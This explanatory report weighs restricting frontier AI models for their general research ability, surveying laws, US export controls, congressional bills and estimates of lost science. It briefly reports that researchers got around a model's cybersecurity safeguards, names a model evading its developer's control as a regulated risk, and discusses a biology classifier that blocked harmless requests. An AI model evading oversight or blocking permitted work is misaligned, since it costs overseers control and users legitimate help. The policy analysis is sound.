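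Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to consider it. This is encouraging, although considering a job is different from taking it, and grant recipients may have differed from the others to begin with. Some of the money also went to scientists it was not meant for. In 2007 American government auditors found that more than half of the scientists paid by a related US programme had never claimed weapons experience.

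Biologists once restricted their own research. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, worried about the new ability to combine DNA from different organisms, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone some experiments. The following February about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stronger physical and biological barriers for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. In August 2026 the agency proposed a replacement that it says would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research" (NIH, 2026).

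Asilomar, often cited as a model for AI, worked partly because scientists in a small field could identify the experiments that worried them, and most of them needed public grants and their colleagues' respect. AI companies are competing for customers, and general research ability isn't a specific experiment that they could agree to postpone. Self-restraint is also much better at preventing accidents than at stopping people who want to cause harm. Asilomar's organisers left biological warfare off the agenda, and in those same years the Soviet Union was expanding its secret weapons programme.

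### How a model differs from an expert

A model can help far more people than a scientist can. Suppose one in a million people who want research help intends to make a weapon. A professor who advises 200 people over a career has about a one in 5,000 chance of meeting such a person, while a model with 100 million users would have about 100 of them. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a society might tolerate a risk from an individual that it wouldn't tolerate from a model. Scale also makes a mistaken restriction more harmful, since nearly 100 million other users would lose help with harmless work.

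The theft of an AI model is far more serious than the defection of a scientist because a model can be copied. A scientist can work in only one laboratory at a time, while a foreign government could run a thousand copies of a stolen model in parallel. This is a strong argument for securing models but a much weaker one for restricting public access, because a customer who asks a model about a failed experiment receives an answer, not the model.

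More copies of a model don't always produce more results. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that when ideas take almost no effort to produce, research is limited by the money, equipment and materials needed to test them. In biology and chemistry, this makes the older controls on materials more valuable. This limit is less reassuring in fields such as cryptography, where a model can test its ideas on a computer, as one did with HAWK.

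A scientist who breaks the rules can lose their career or their freedom. Roth went to prison, and American biologists who break the new funding rules may go five years without grants. A scientist might also refuse a suspicious request or report the person who made it. No comparable penalty deters a model, so its developer has to build in the refusals. But a model won't seek work in Iran, as a scientist might when their salary stops, and it is unlikely to resent its employer as a human insider might. The person asking a model for help can still lose their career or freedom if somebody can find out what they asked.

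Monitoring the help a model gives is easier than monitoring the help a scientist gives. Nobody records what a professor tells a student in a corridor, but an AI company can log every conversation with its model and suspend an account that looks dangerous. Logging weakens the case for blocking research help in advance, because the company can respond to what people do. But it helps only if someone recognises the danger in time, and a request for help with a failed experimental control may look the same whether the project involves a crop or a weapon. Logging also gives the company records of scientists' unpublished ideas, which many scientists would reasonably dislike.

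A company can also change a model for all its users at once, as Anthropic did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology block after two months, whereas nobody can make a scientist forget how to run an experiment. Releasing a model with light restrictions is therefore less risky, because the company can tighten them later. Starting with strict restrictions also does less harm, provided the company loosens them when the evidence improves.

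Developers lose most of this control if they publish a model's parameters. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes an academic group that built an open model of genomes and excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Within a few weeks, other scientists had trained the model on the kind of data the group had excluded.

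## Does any law restrict a model for its general ability?

Some laws single out AI models for their general ability, but mostly to decide which developers must test their models and report on them. Officials who want to keep a model from the public usually need evidence of a more specific danger.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal trigger based on general ability. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," a category meant for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer, taking into account its benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

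The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the compute threshold. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The developer must then:

- test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce any systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and other attacks

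None of this forbids release or requires the developer to get approval first. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is unclear whether the Commission could use this power against a model only because of its general scientific ability. The Act's definition of systemic risk is broad and includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. But the precautionary argument is about harms that nobody has foreseen, which are hard to fit within this wording. In 2025, experts wrote a more specific voluntary code to help companies comply. It names four risks that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

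The Act also exempts models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research. Lawmakers evidently didn't regard research use as a reason for extra caution.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. Developers must tell the state about serious safety incidents and publish a report when they release such a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency and building evidence for later regulation, without freezing the technology.

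The frameworks have to address catastrophic risks, which the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also lists the ways a model must contribute to the harm, and skill at research isn't one of them. The model must give expert-level help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

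California can, however, fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If a company promised to restrict any model above a certain level of research ability, the state could fine it for breaking that promise. This gives companies a reason to promise less, and they can revise their frameworks if they publish and explain the changes.

New York's RAISE Act is due to impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

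Both state laws require the harm to come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A model that made a hundred small weapons projects slightly more likely to succeed might pose a serious danger overall without meeting that requirement. A general skill could cause harm in this way, among others, so the state laws don't cover everything that worries supporters of a general trigger.

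California considered a stricter law in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee frontier models, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. A trigger based on general research ability is open to the same objection, since it would cover even harmless uses, such as answering a question about tomato DNA.

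Since 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the government before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rule restricts release, but it applies because of a service's potential political influence rather than its research ability.

### The June 2026 export controls

No general U.S. law requires developers to get federal approval before releasing a model. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On June 12, his administration used a compulsory power.

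Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. On June 12 it placed export controls on both models, as Anthropic recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

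The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, much as deemed-export rules restrict what a professor may share with a foreign student. They took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a suspension of nearly three weeks.

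A specific cybersecurity hazard triggered the restriction, but every user in the United States and abroad lost access, including scientists whose work had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A narrow trigger can therefore produce a very broad restriction if the company has no way to apply a narrower one.

Anthropic thinks the danger was small. It tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all of them could reproduce the most serious example in the Amazon report. If that's right, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

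Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Also, officials who hear of a flaw in the safeguards on a model that is exceptionally good at hacking can't know how serious it is until someone tests it, and here the review took about two weeks. A power to suspend a model briefly while experts investigate would make sense, but this order gave Anthropic no time to find a way to keep serving people the order didn't cover.

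To make such decisions less arbitrary, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for how serious a safeguard failure is. The scale would rate a failure by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A government could also use the first criterion for research ability, but the rest apply only once someone has identified a harmful use.

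### Government requests

A government can limit a release without ordering it. Later in June, OpenAI initially released all three GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The models already had High hazard ratings, so this isn't a clear example of a restriction based on general ability.

OpenAI may have felt little freedom to refuse the request, since a competitor had just lost its two newest models to a government order. Informal pressure like this is flexible, but users who think the government has asked for too much have no published standard to cite.

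The administration's approach has since become more demanding. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) suggest that the approach already amounts to requiring approval before release. They also report that the White House SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

Export law might also allow a restriction based on general ability. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and officials could argue that an exceptionally good AI scientist is such a technology. The Biden administration tried a similar restriction in January 2025. Its rule required a licence to send the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to much of the world, regardless of what the models were good at. The rule did not cover the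 answers a model gives. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply.

### Proposals before Congress

As of December 2026, members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much the government would have to show before blocking a model.

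| Proposal | What could stop a model | Would research ability alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (July version) | An imminent catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not |
| **MONITOR Act** (introduced December 3) | Failure to get approval before release | Depends on the standard for approval |
| **SAFE AI Act** (draft of December 2) | An unacceptable danger, or failure to meet federal safety standards | Possibly, through limits on how fast capabilities grow |
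| **Anthropic's draft** (leaked in October) | An imminent risk of mass harm from one of three causes | No |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers based on training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 calculations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is the least likely of the three to restrict a model for its research ability.

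Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which keeps a model unavailable until the regulator approves it, whereas an emergency power leaves it available until the government shows that it is dangerous. A cautious regulator might delay a model that is brilliant at science because nobody could rule out unknown dangers, even if the model passed every hazard test. Whether the regulator could lawfully refuse approval on that basis would depend on the law's criteria and how courts read them.

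The proposed SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The bill also includes a fairly conventional emergency power, which would apply to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," as Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

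One unusual power would let the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities." If a bound allowed a company's models to gain ten points a year on a broad index of ability, a model that gained 15 would breach it even if nobody could name a harm that the extra five points made possible. This power is the closest in the three bills to a general-ability trigger, although it would restrict development more directly than access. CAISI could also require human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

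Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about seven more flagship models in that time.

Anthropic's draft bill is much narrower. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft wouldn't let the government block a model just for automating AI research, even though Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold for that. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might even make it legally harder to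 stop a dangerous release than it is today.

### Rules that trigger testing or monitoring

Other proposals treat general ability as a reason for closer scrutiny. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make government testing mandatory for developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), gives AI's advance towards human-level ability "in virtually all domains" as one reason for testing.

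OpenAI has also proposed mandatory testing by CAISI before release. But CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the testing overran a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is closer to the early-warning view. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides presents it as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who wanted governments to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. CAISI would measure research ability directly instead of relying on compute, but only for AI research.

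### How much a regulator should have to prove

These bills require a danger to be "imminent". Nobody can show that a danger is imminent without naming it, so a regulator under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft could never act on the precautionary argument. People who accept that argument will think these bills make the government wait too long.

The June episode is a good reason to keep some such requirement. The government used a broad power quickly and without a published standard, which may have stopped millions of harmless uses of a model. A power to block models for general research ability would be broader still, and the developer would have trouble contesting an order that named no particular harm. Officials could also use it to punish a company they disliked. Licensing with clear criteria and a right of appeal would reduce these problems, but criteria for dangerous research ability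 seem hard to write, judging by the developers' own thresholds.

Congress has little time to settle the question this year. Any bill it hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

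## How much legitimate science would be lost?

Most laboratories would probably lose a modest amount of research, because they could switch to a slightly weaker model. A few would lose much more, because only the restricted model can do what they need. The remarkable scientific results AI produced in 2026 are a poor guide to how much research a restriction would prevent. Developers got many of them in-house with models the public couldn't use, and some of the others came from specialised systems that a restriction on general research ability wouldn't cover.

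### How to calculate the loss

Scientists who lost access to a restricted model would keep working with the best model they could still use. The loss to science would therefore be only the difference between what they would have achieved with the restricted model and what they would achieve with the permitted one.

Suppose a laboratory works at 1.5 times its old pace with the frontier model and 1.3 times with the permitted one. In six months, it could do work that used to take nine months if it had the frontier model, or 7.8 months if it had the permitted one. Under the restriction, it would therefore lose 1.2 months of work at its old pace. Comparing the frontier model with no AI would put the loss at three months, overstating it by a factor of 2.5.

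| What the laboratory uses for six months | Pace | Old-pace work done | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frontier model | 1.5 | 9 months | None |
| A competitor's model that is nearly as good | 1.45 | 8.7 months | 0.3 months |
| The permitted model in the example | 1.3 | 7.8 months | 1.2 months |
| No AI | 1.0 | 6 months | 3 months |

These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters who imposes the restriction. If one company restricts its model, scientists can switch to a competitor's. If a government restricts every model above some level of ability, the best model scientists can use will be weaker, so the loss will be larger.

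The laboratory in the example could make up the missing work in about three and a half weeks once it got the frontier model back, but 10,000 such laboratories would together lose 1,000 years of work.

The calculation changes when no other model can do the frontier model's task. If the scientists can still do it by hand, they return to their old pace and lose three months of work. If they can't, the project stops and the result arrives at least six months late. A six-month delay to a theorem with no immediate use may hurt only the mathematician who wanted to prove it, but the same delay to a treatment that would save 1,000 lives a year means 500 more deaths.

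### Mathematics and physics

The most dramatic evidence comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December, AI results resolved 32 of the top 100, which is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counts 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

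Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. At that price, a mathematics department with access to the model could afford to try its own favourite problems. Most attempts would probably fail, since OpenAI got a result on only about one problem in 11.

But a restriction on public access wouldn't have prevented these 372 results, because OpenAI ran the model itself. It wouldn't have prevented the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November either, because, according to djbinder, an Anthropic employee found it with internal Claude models. Mathematicians outside the companies would mainly have lost the chance to choose the problems.

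They might also have lost help with reading the proofs. The day after OpenAI's release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that almost all of the proofs were apparently not yet understood by any human (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI and used GPT-6 Astra to piece together claims scattered through it. A permitted model might have been good enough for that, even if it couldn't have found the proof.

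Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expects some to appear once people understand the ideas. A delay of several months would therefore do little immediate harm outside mathematics.

Faster progress also has a downside. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) worries that AI is using up the supply of good open problems. People can invent new problems endlessly, but solving most of them would teach nobody anything. If Tao is right, solving a famous problem quickly may waste some of its value. Restricting public access to the models would do little to conserve these problems if AI companies kept working through them in-house.

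Matt von Hippel, who once worked in theoretical physics, wanted a test that he knew was hard, so he challenged AI companies to do a calculation that seemed to need an unreasonable amount of computation. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that Claude succeeded about a month later. The calculation concerned how particles interact in a simplified theory, so again the immediate benefit was to other physicists.

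### Protein design

Protein design offers a rare direct comparison between a frontier model and a weaker one. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an attempt to design binders, small proteins that attach to a particular target. Many drugs work by binding to a target, but a good binder is only the first step towards a drug.

Anthropic gave the models a long set of instructions, specialised design software and a large computing budget, then left them to choose and refine the designs. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. The models found binders for 14 of 15 targets. None of their 90 designs worked on the remaining target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface.

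| Who designed the proteins | Share that bound to their target |
|---|---|
| Typical design campaign | 10–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because both models worked on all the targets together for 48 hours. Opus 4.8 was also the fallback for blocked requests when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June. For every 100 designs tested, a laboratory would get about 27 binders with Mythos Preview and about 23 with Opus 4.8. It would therefore lose about four binders by switching to Opus 4.8, compared with 12 to 17 by switching to ordinary methods. With Opus 4.8, it could make up the difference by testing about 18% more designs.

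Even that gap might be due to chance. Each model seems to have submitted about 390 designs in this part of the experiment, so the difference is only about 16 binders. A model that is weaker overall can still be the only one that succeeds at a particular task. Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, a target of some very successful arthritis drugs, while Mythos Preview found none.

The gap may have grown since. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs worked across 12 targets. Anthropic hasn't published a matching result for a less capable model from the same period, so it is hard to tell how much legitimate science a restriction on Mythos 5.1 would prevent.

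Some of the benefit came from tools that scientists could use without any version of Claude. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, argues that Claude did so well mainly because it scored its designs with ESMFold2, an open model released a few months earlier. Anthropic had instructed Claude to use it. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, agrees that the specialised models supplied the knowledge of proteins, but thinks the real advance is that people who aren't protein designers can now run these models using plain language. If so, a restriction would hurt experienced protein designers least. A small laboratory without a protein designer would depend more on whether the permitted model could run the same tools.

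### Faster software for biologists

Anthropic also used Claude to speed up the open models that biologists use to predict and design molecules. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal research model took just under four weeks to make more than 30 of them about four times faster on average. It also reduced their memory use, so scientists can study larger groups of molecules on a single server.

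Anthropic had allowed Claude to spend up to $10,000 on computing for each protein target. If that whole budget went to running software that is now four times as fast, the same work would cost $2,500.

Anthropic released the faster code for these 30 models to everyone, so scientists can benefit from it without access to the AI that wrote it. Restricting that AI to Anthropic's staff means outside scientists lose only the improvements they would have made with it to other software. Mythos 5.1, a somewhat weaker AI, had earlier sped up seven biology models by as much as 2.5 times, so it could have supplied part of the benefit.

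### Everyday chemistry and drug development

Some of the most useful results come from models nobody was proposing to restrict. In the chemistry test that Anthropic published with its protein results, the publicly available Claude Opus 5 analysed raw measurements of a compound to check its structure and purity. It finished in 23 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. It also suggested a follow-up test that the laboratory had independently run.

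How much time this saves depends on the comparison. Anthropic says a chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour, but this laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on work for one of the two measurements. The finished report took four days, mostly because of other work. The test covered only one routine sample.

Drug companies report larger gains. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes several months of work with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb. At the rate reported in Udinmwen's *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (2026), an hour of reviewing would take less than seven minutes. But reviewing documents faster takes little scientific skill, and an older model might achieve most of the speedup. Companies also choose which successes to announce, so these figures probably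 overstate what a typical laboratory would gain.

### The enzyme dispute

On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presented what the company called an autonomous discovery. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, as an odd pattern of repeated DNA and later adapted it into a gene-editing tool.

Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and produced 19 reports for scientists to review. One agent noticed a run of repeated DNA beside an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce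 a set of distinct short RNAs. Anthropic hasn't yet shown that the enzyme is active or determined what the system does.

Critics dispute two claims, the first of which is that this was a discovery. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, one biologist argued in a post that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

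The second is that Claude found the pattern first and on its own. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished doctoral work had already described it, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had also been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations, which Anthropic denies. He has stopped using Claude.

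Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute over who was first because the earlier work was unpublished. But if Mestre is right, his team would have published the pattern anyway, and restricting Mythos 5 would have delayed this finding by a few months at most. If he is wrong, the loss to science is still uncertain, because nobody knows whether the enzyme is useful or whether a weaker model would have found the repeats.

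### Diagnosis and hurricanes

Diagnosis uses many of the same skills as research. A doctor forms a hypothesis, chooses a test and changes course when the result is surprising. A restriction based on general research ability might therefore affect medical uses too, even though diagnosis isn't usually research.

In a study published in Science in October, Microsoft gave simulated cases to its AI system, MAI-DxO, and to generalist physicians. Both could ask questions and order tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from a medical journal, while physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

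On emergency cases, that is 33 more correct diagnoses per 100. Under a restriction, doctors would lose fewer than 33 because they could still use a permitted model. If that model reached 75%, they would lose five correct diagnoses per 100, which would still be serious across a large hospital. The cases were simulated, so the gains for real patients could be smaller.

AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day hurricane forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day of warning could save many lives. A sensible test of general research ability wouldn't restrict this model, because a weather model can't plan an experiment or explain why one failed. Forecasting is therefore a bad example of what society would lose under this kind of restriction, though people sometimes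 cite it in discussions of restricting AI.

### What happens in ordinary research

The large studies of working scientists measure publications, which are easier to count than discoveries. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

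Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so AI probably didn't cause the whole difference. Most of the papers also predate today's language models and used older kinds of machine learning.

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before formal review. It used signs of AI in the text to identify authors who had started writing with language models, and found that their output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. But many of the extra papers were well written and scientifically weak, and polished prose stopped being a sign of good work. Some of the increase therefore has little scientific value, and a model that the restrictions still allowed could probably help with writing almost as well as the best one.

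Studies disagree about whether AI narrows research. Hao and colleagues found that it shrank the range of topics scientists studied by 4.6%, as people moved towards areas with plenty of data. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who wrote with AI cited a more varied set of earlier work. Both findings could be true, since a scientist can read more widely while working on the same problem as everyone else. If AI does narrow research, a restriction probably wouldn't reverse it, because the permitted model would push scientists in much the same direction.

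Controlled trials have been less encouraging, though they tested older models. In Active Site's trial, AI made no detectable difference to whether novices completed the core laboratory tasks. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. Scientists who report that AI has sped up their work could be making the same mistake.

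METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, and the results pointed towards a speedup. But the estimate was unreliable because some developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Their reluctance suggests they valued the tools highly, whatever the effect on their speed.

Bad data has misled people too. A widely discussed 2024 paper claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they used AI. In 2025 MIT, where the paper's author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data.

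Scientists who use current models say they work faster but still run into familiar weaknesses. Researchers who had tried Claude Science, Anthropic's product for laboratories, told The Scientist that it needed to get better at judging a study's quality instead of just counting the papers that support an idea. That limits how much the best model helps with ordinary research, where much of the work is deciding which results to believe.

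None of these studies compared what scientists achieve with the newest model and with the best model that would remain available under a restriction. A better experiment would randomly assign working scientists to one or the other and compare their results after several months. Until someone does this, any estimate of the total loss is mostly a guess. The evidence gives no reason to think that a typical laboratory would lose benefits close to the gains seen in mathematics.

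### Trials and laboratory work

A faster model doesn't make cells grow faster or patients more willing to join a trial. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs $2.6 billion, and point out that this cost has roughly doubled every nine years despite better computer-aided design. They expect AI to speed up science most in fields where a computer can check the answer.

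Slow stages like these limit both the benefit of a frontier model and the loss from restricting it. Anthropic claimed in June that Mythos 5 had made some parts of drug design about ten times faster, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including one year of design. Making design ten times faster shortens the process to 9.1 years. If the permitted model makes design only five times faster, the process takes 9.2 years, so the restriction delays the drug by about five weeks.

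The loss is smaller still if a laboratory already has more designs than it can test, because slower design only shortens the queue.

If only the frontier model can find a drug, a restriction that delays the discovery by six months means patients get the drug six months later, even if the trials take eight years.

Good judgement about what to test also matters more when tests are slow and expensive. Suppose a company can afford 100 drug trials, and 10 would normally succeed. By helping it choose better candidates, the permitted model might raise that number to 12 and the frontier model to 13. The restriction would then result in one fewer successful drug, which an estimate based only on speed would leave out.

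A restriction could slow research proportionally more as laboratories become faster. Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested Claude's proteins, wants to connect models to automated laboratories that make each design, test it and send back the results. It has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells this kind of testing, but faster testing would make design time a larger share of each round. If designing a protein takes one week with the frontier model and two with the permitted one, and testing takes four weeks, the restriction makes each round 20% longer. If an automated laboratory cuts testing to half a week, the same restriction makes each round 67% longer.

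## How have restrictions affected working scientists, and how have they responded?

The restrictions have affected biologists more than any other scientists outside AI research. Since June 2026 biologists have been unable to use Anthropic's strongest public model for their own research, though they can use it for almost anything else. Some have complained publicly, mostly about blocks on harmless work. But nobody seems to have surveyed the affected scientists, and no major academy, society or journal appears to have taken a position on the block.

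### The biology block on Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company said it went further because well-funded groups might seek help with very risky research and because its models had become better at practical scientific work.

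Its main example was a virus-shell test like OpenAI's. Anthropic's models beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. However, Anthropic says shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so a good score falls far short of showing that a model can design a whole virus.

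Anthropic sorts biology requests into clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless. Work on a live vaccine can be dual-use, for example, because making one involves growing the pathogen. The classifier is mainly meant to block harmful and dual-use requests. It also blocks some very likely harmless ones as a safety margin, because people with bad intentions can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. At launch the margin was so wide that the student with the tomato DNA would probably have got an answer from Opus 4.8.

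Anthropic expected the broadest block to frustrate biologists, but preferred it to holding the model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. The better classifier arrived on August 6, 58 days after launch. Waiting for it would have kept programmers and physicists from using Fable 5 until then. The government's export controls took the model offline for nearly three weeks of that period, so the block was in use for only about five and a half weeks.

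For the August revision, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and outside experts, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

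The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much help researchers regained. When Anthropic repeated the figure in September, the company described it as a reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

Anthropic kept the research block for Fable 5.1, released that month, even though the model did not reach the company's next risk tier for chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another model with strong biology safeguards, along with wider access for vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged biology requests still go to Opus 5.

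The fallback has not kept up with the main model. The table shows Anthropic's reported scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research tasks.

| Public model | Biology sent to a weaker model | Model's score | Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (from August) | Most professional research | 24.7% | 29.0% |
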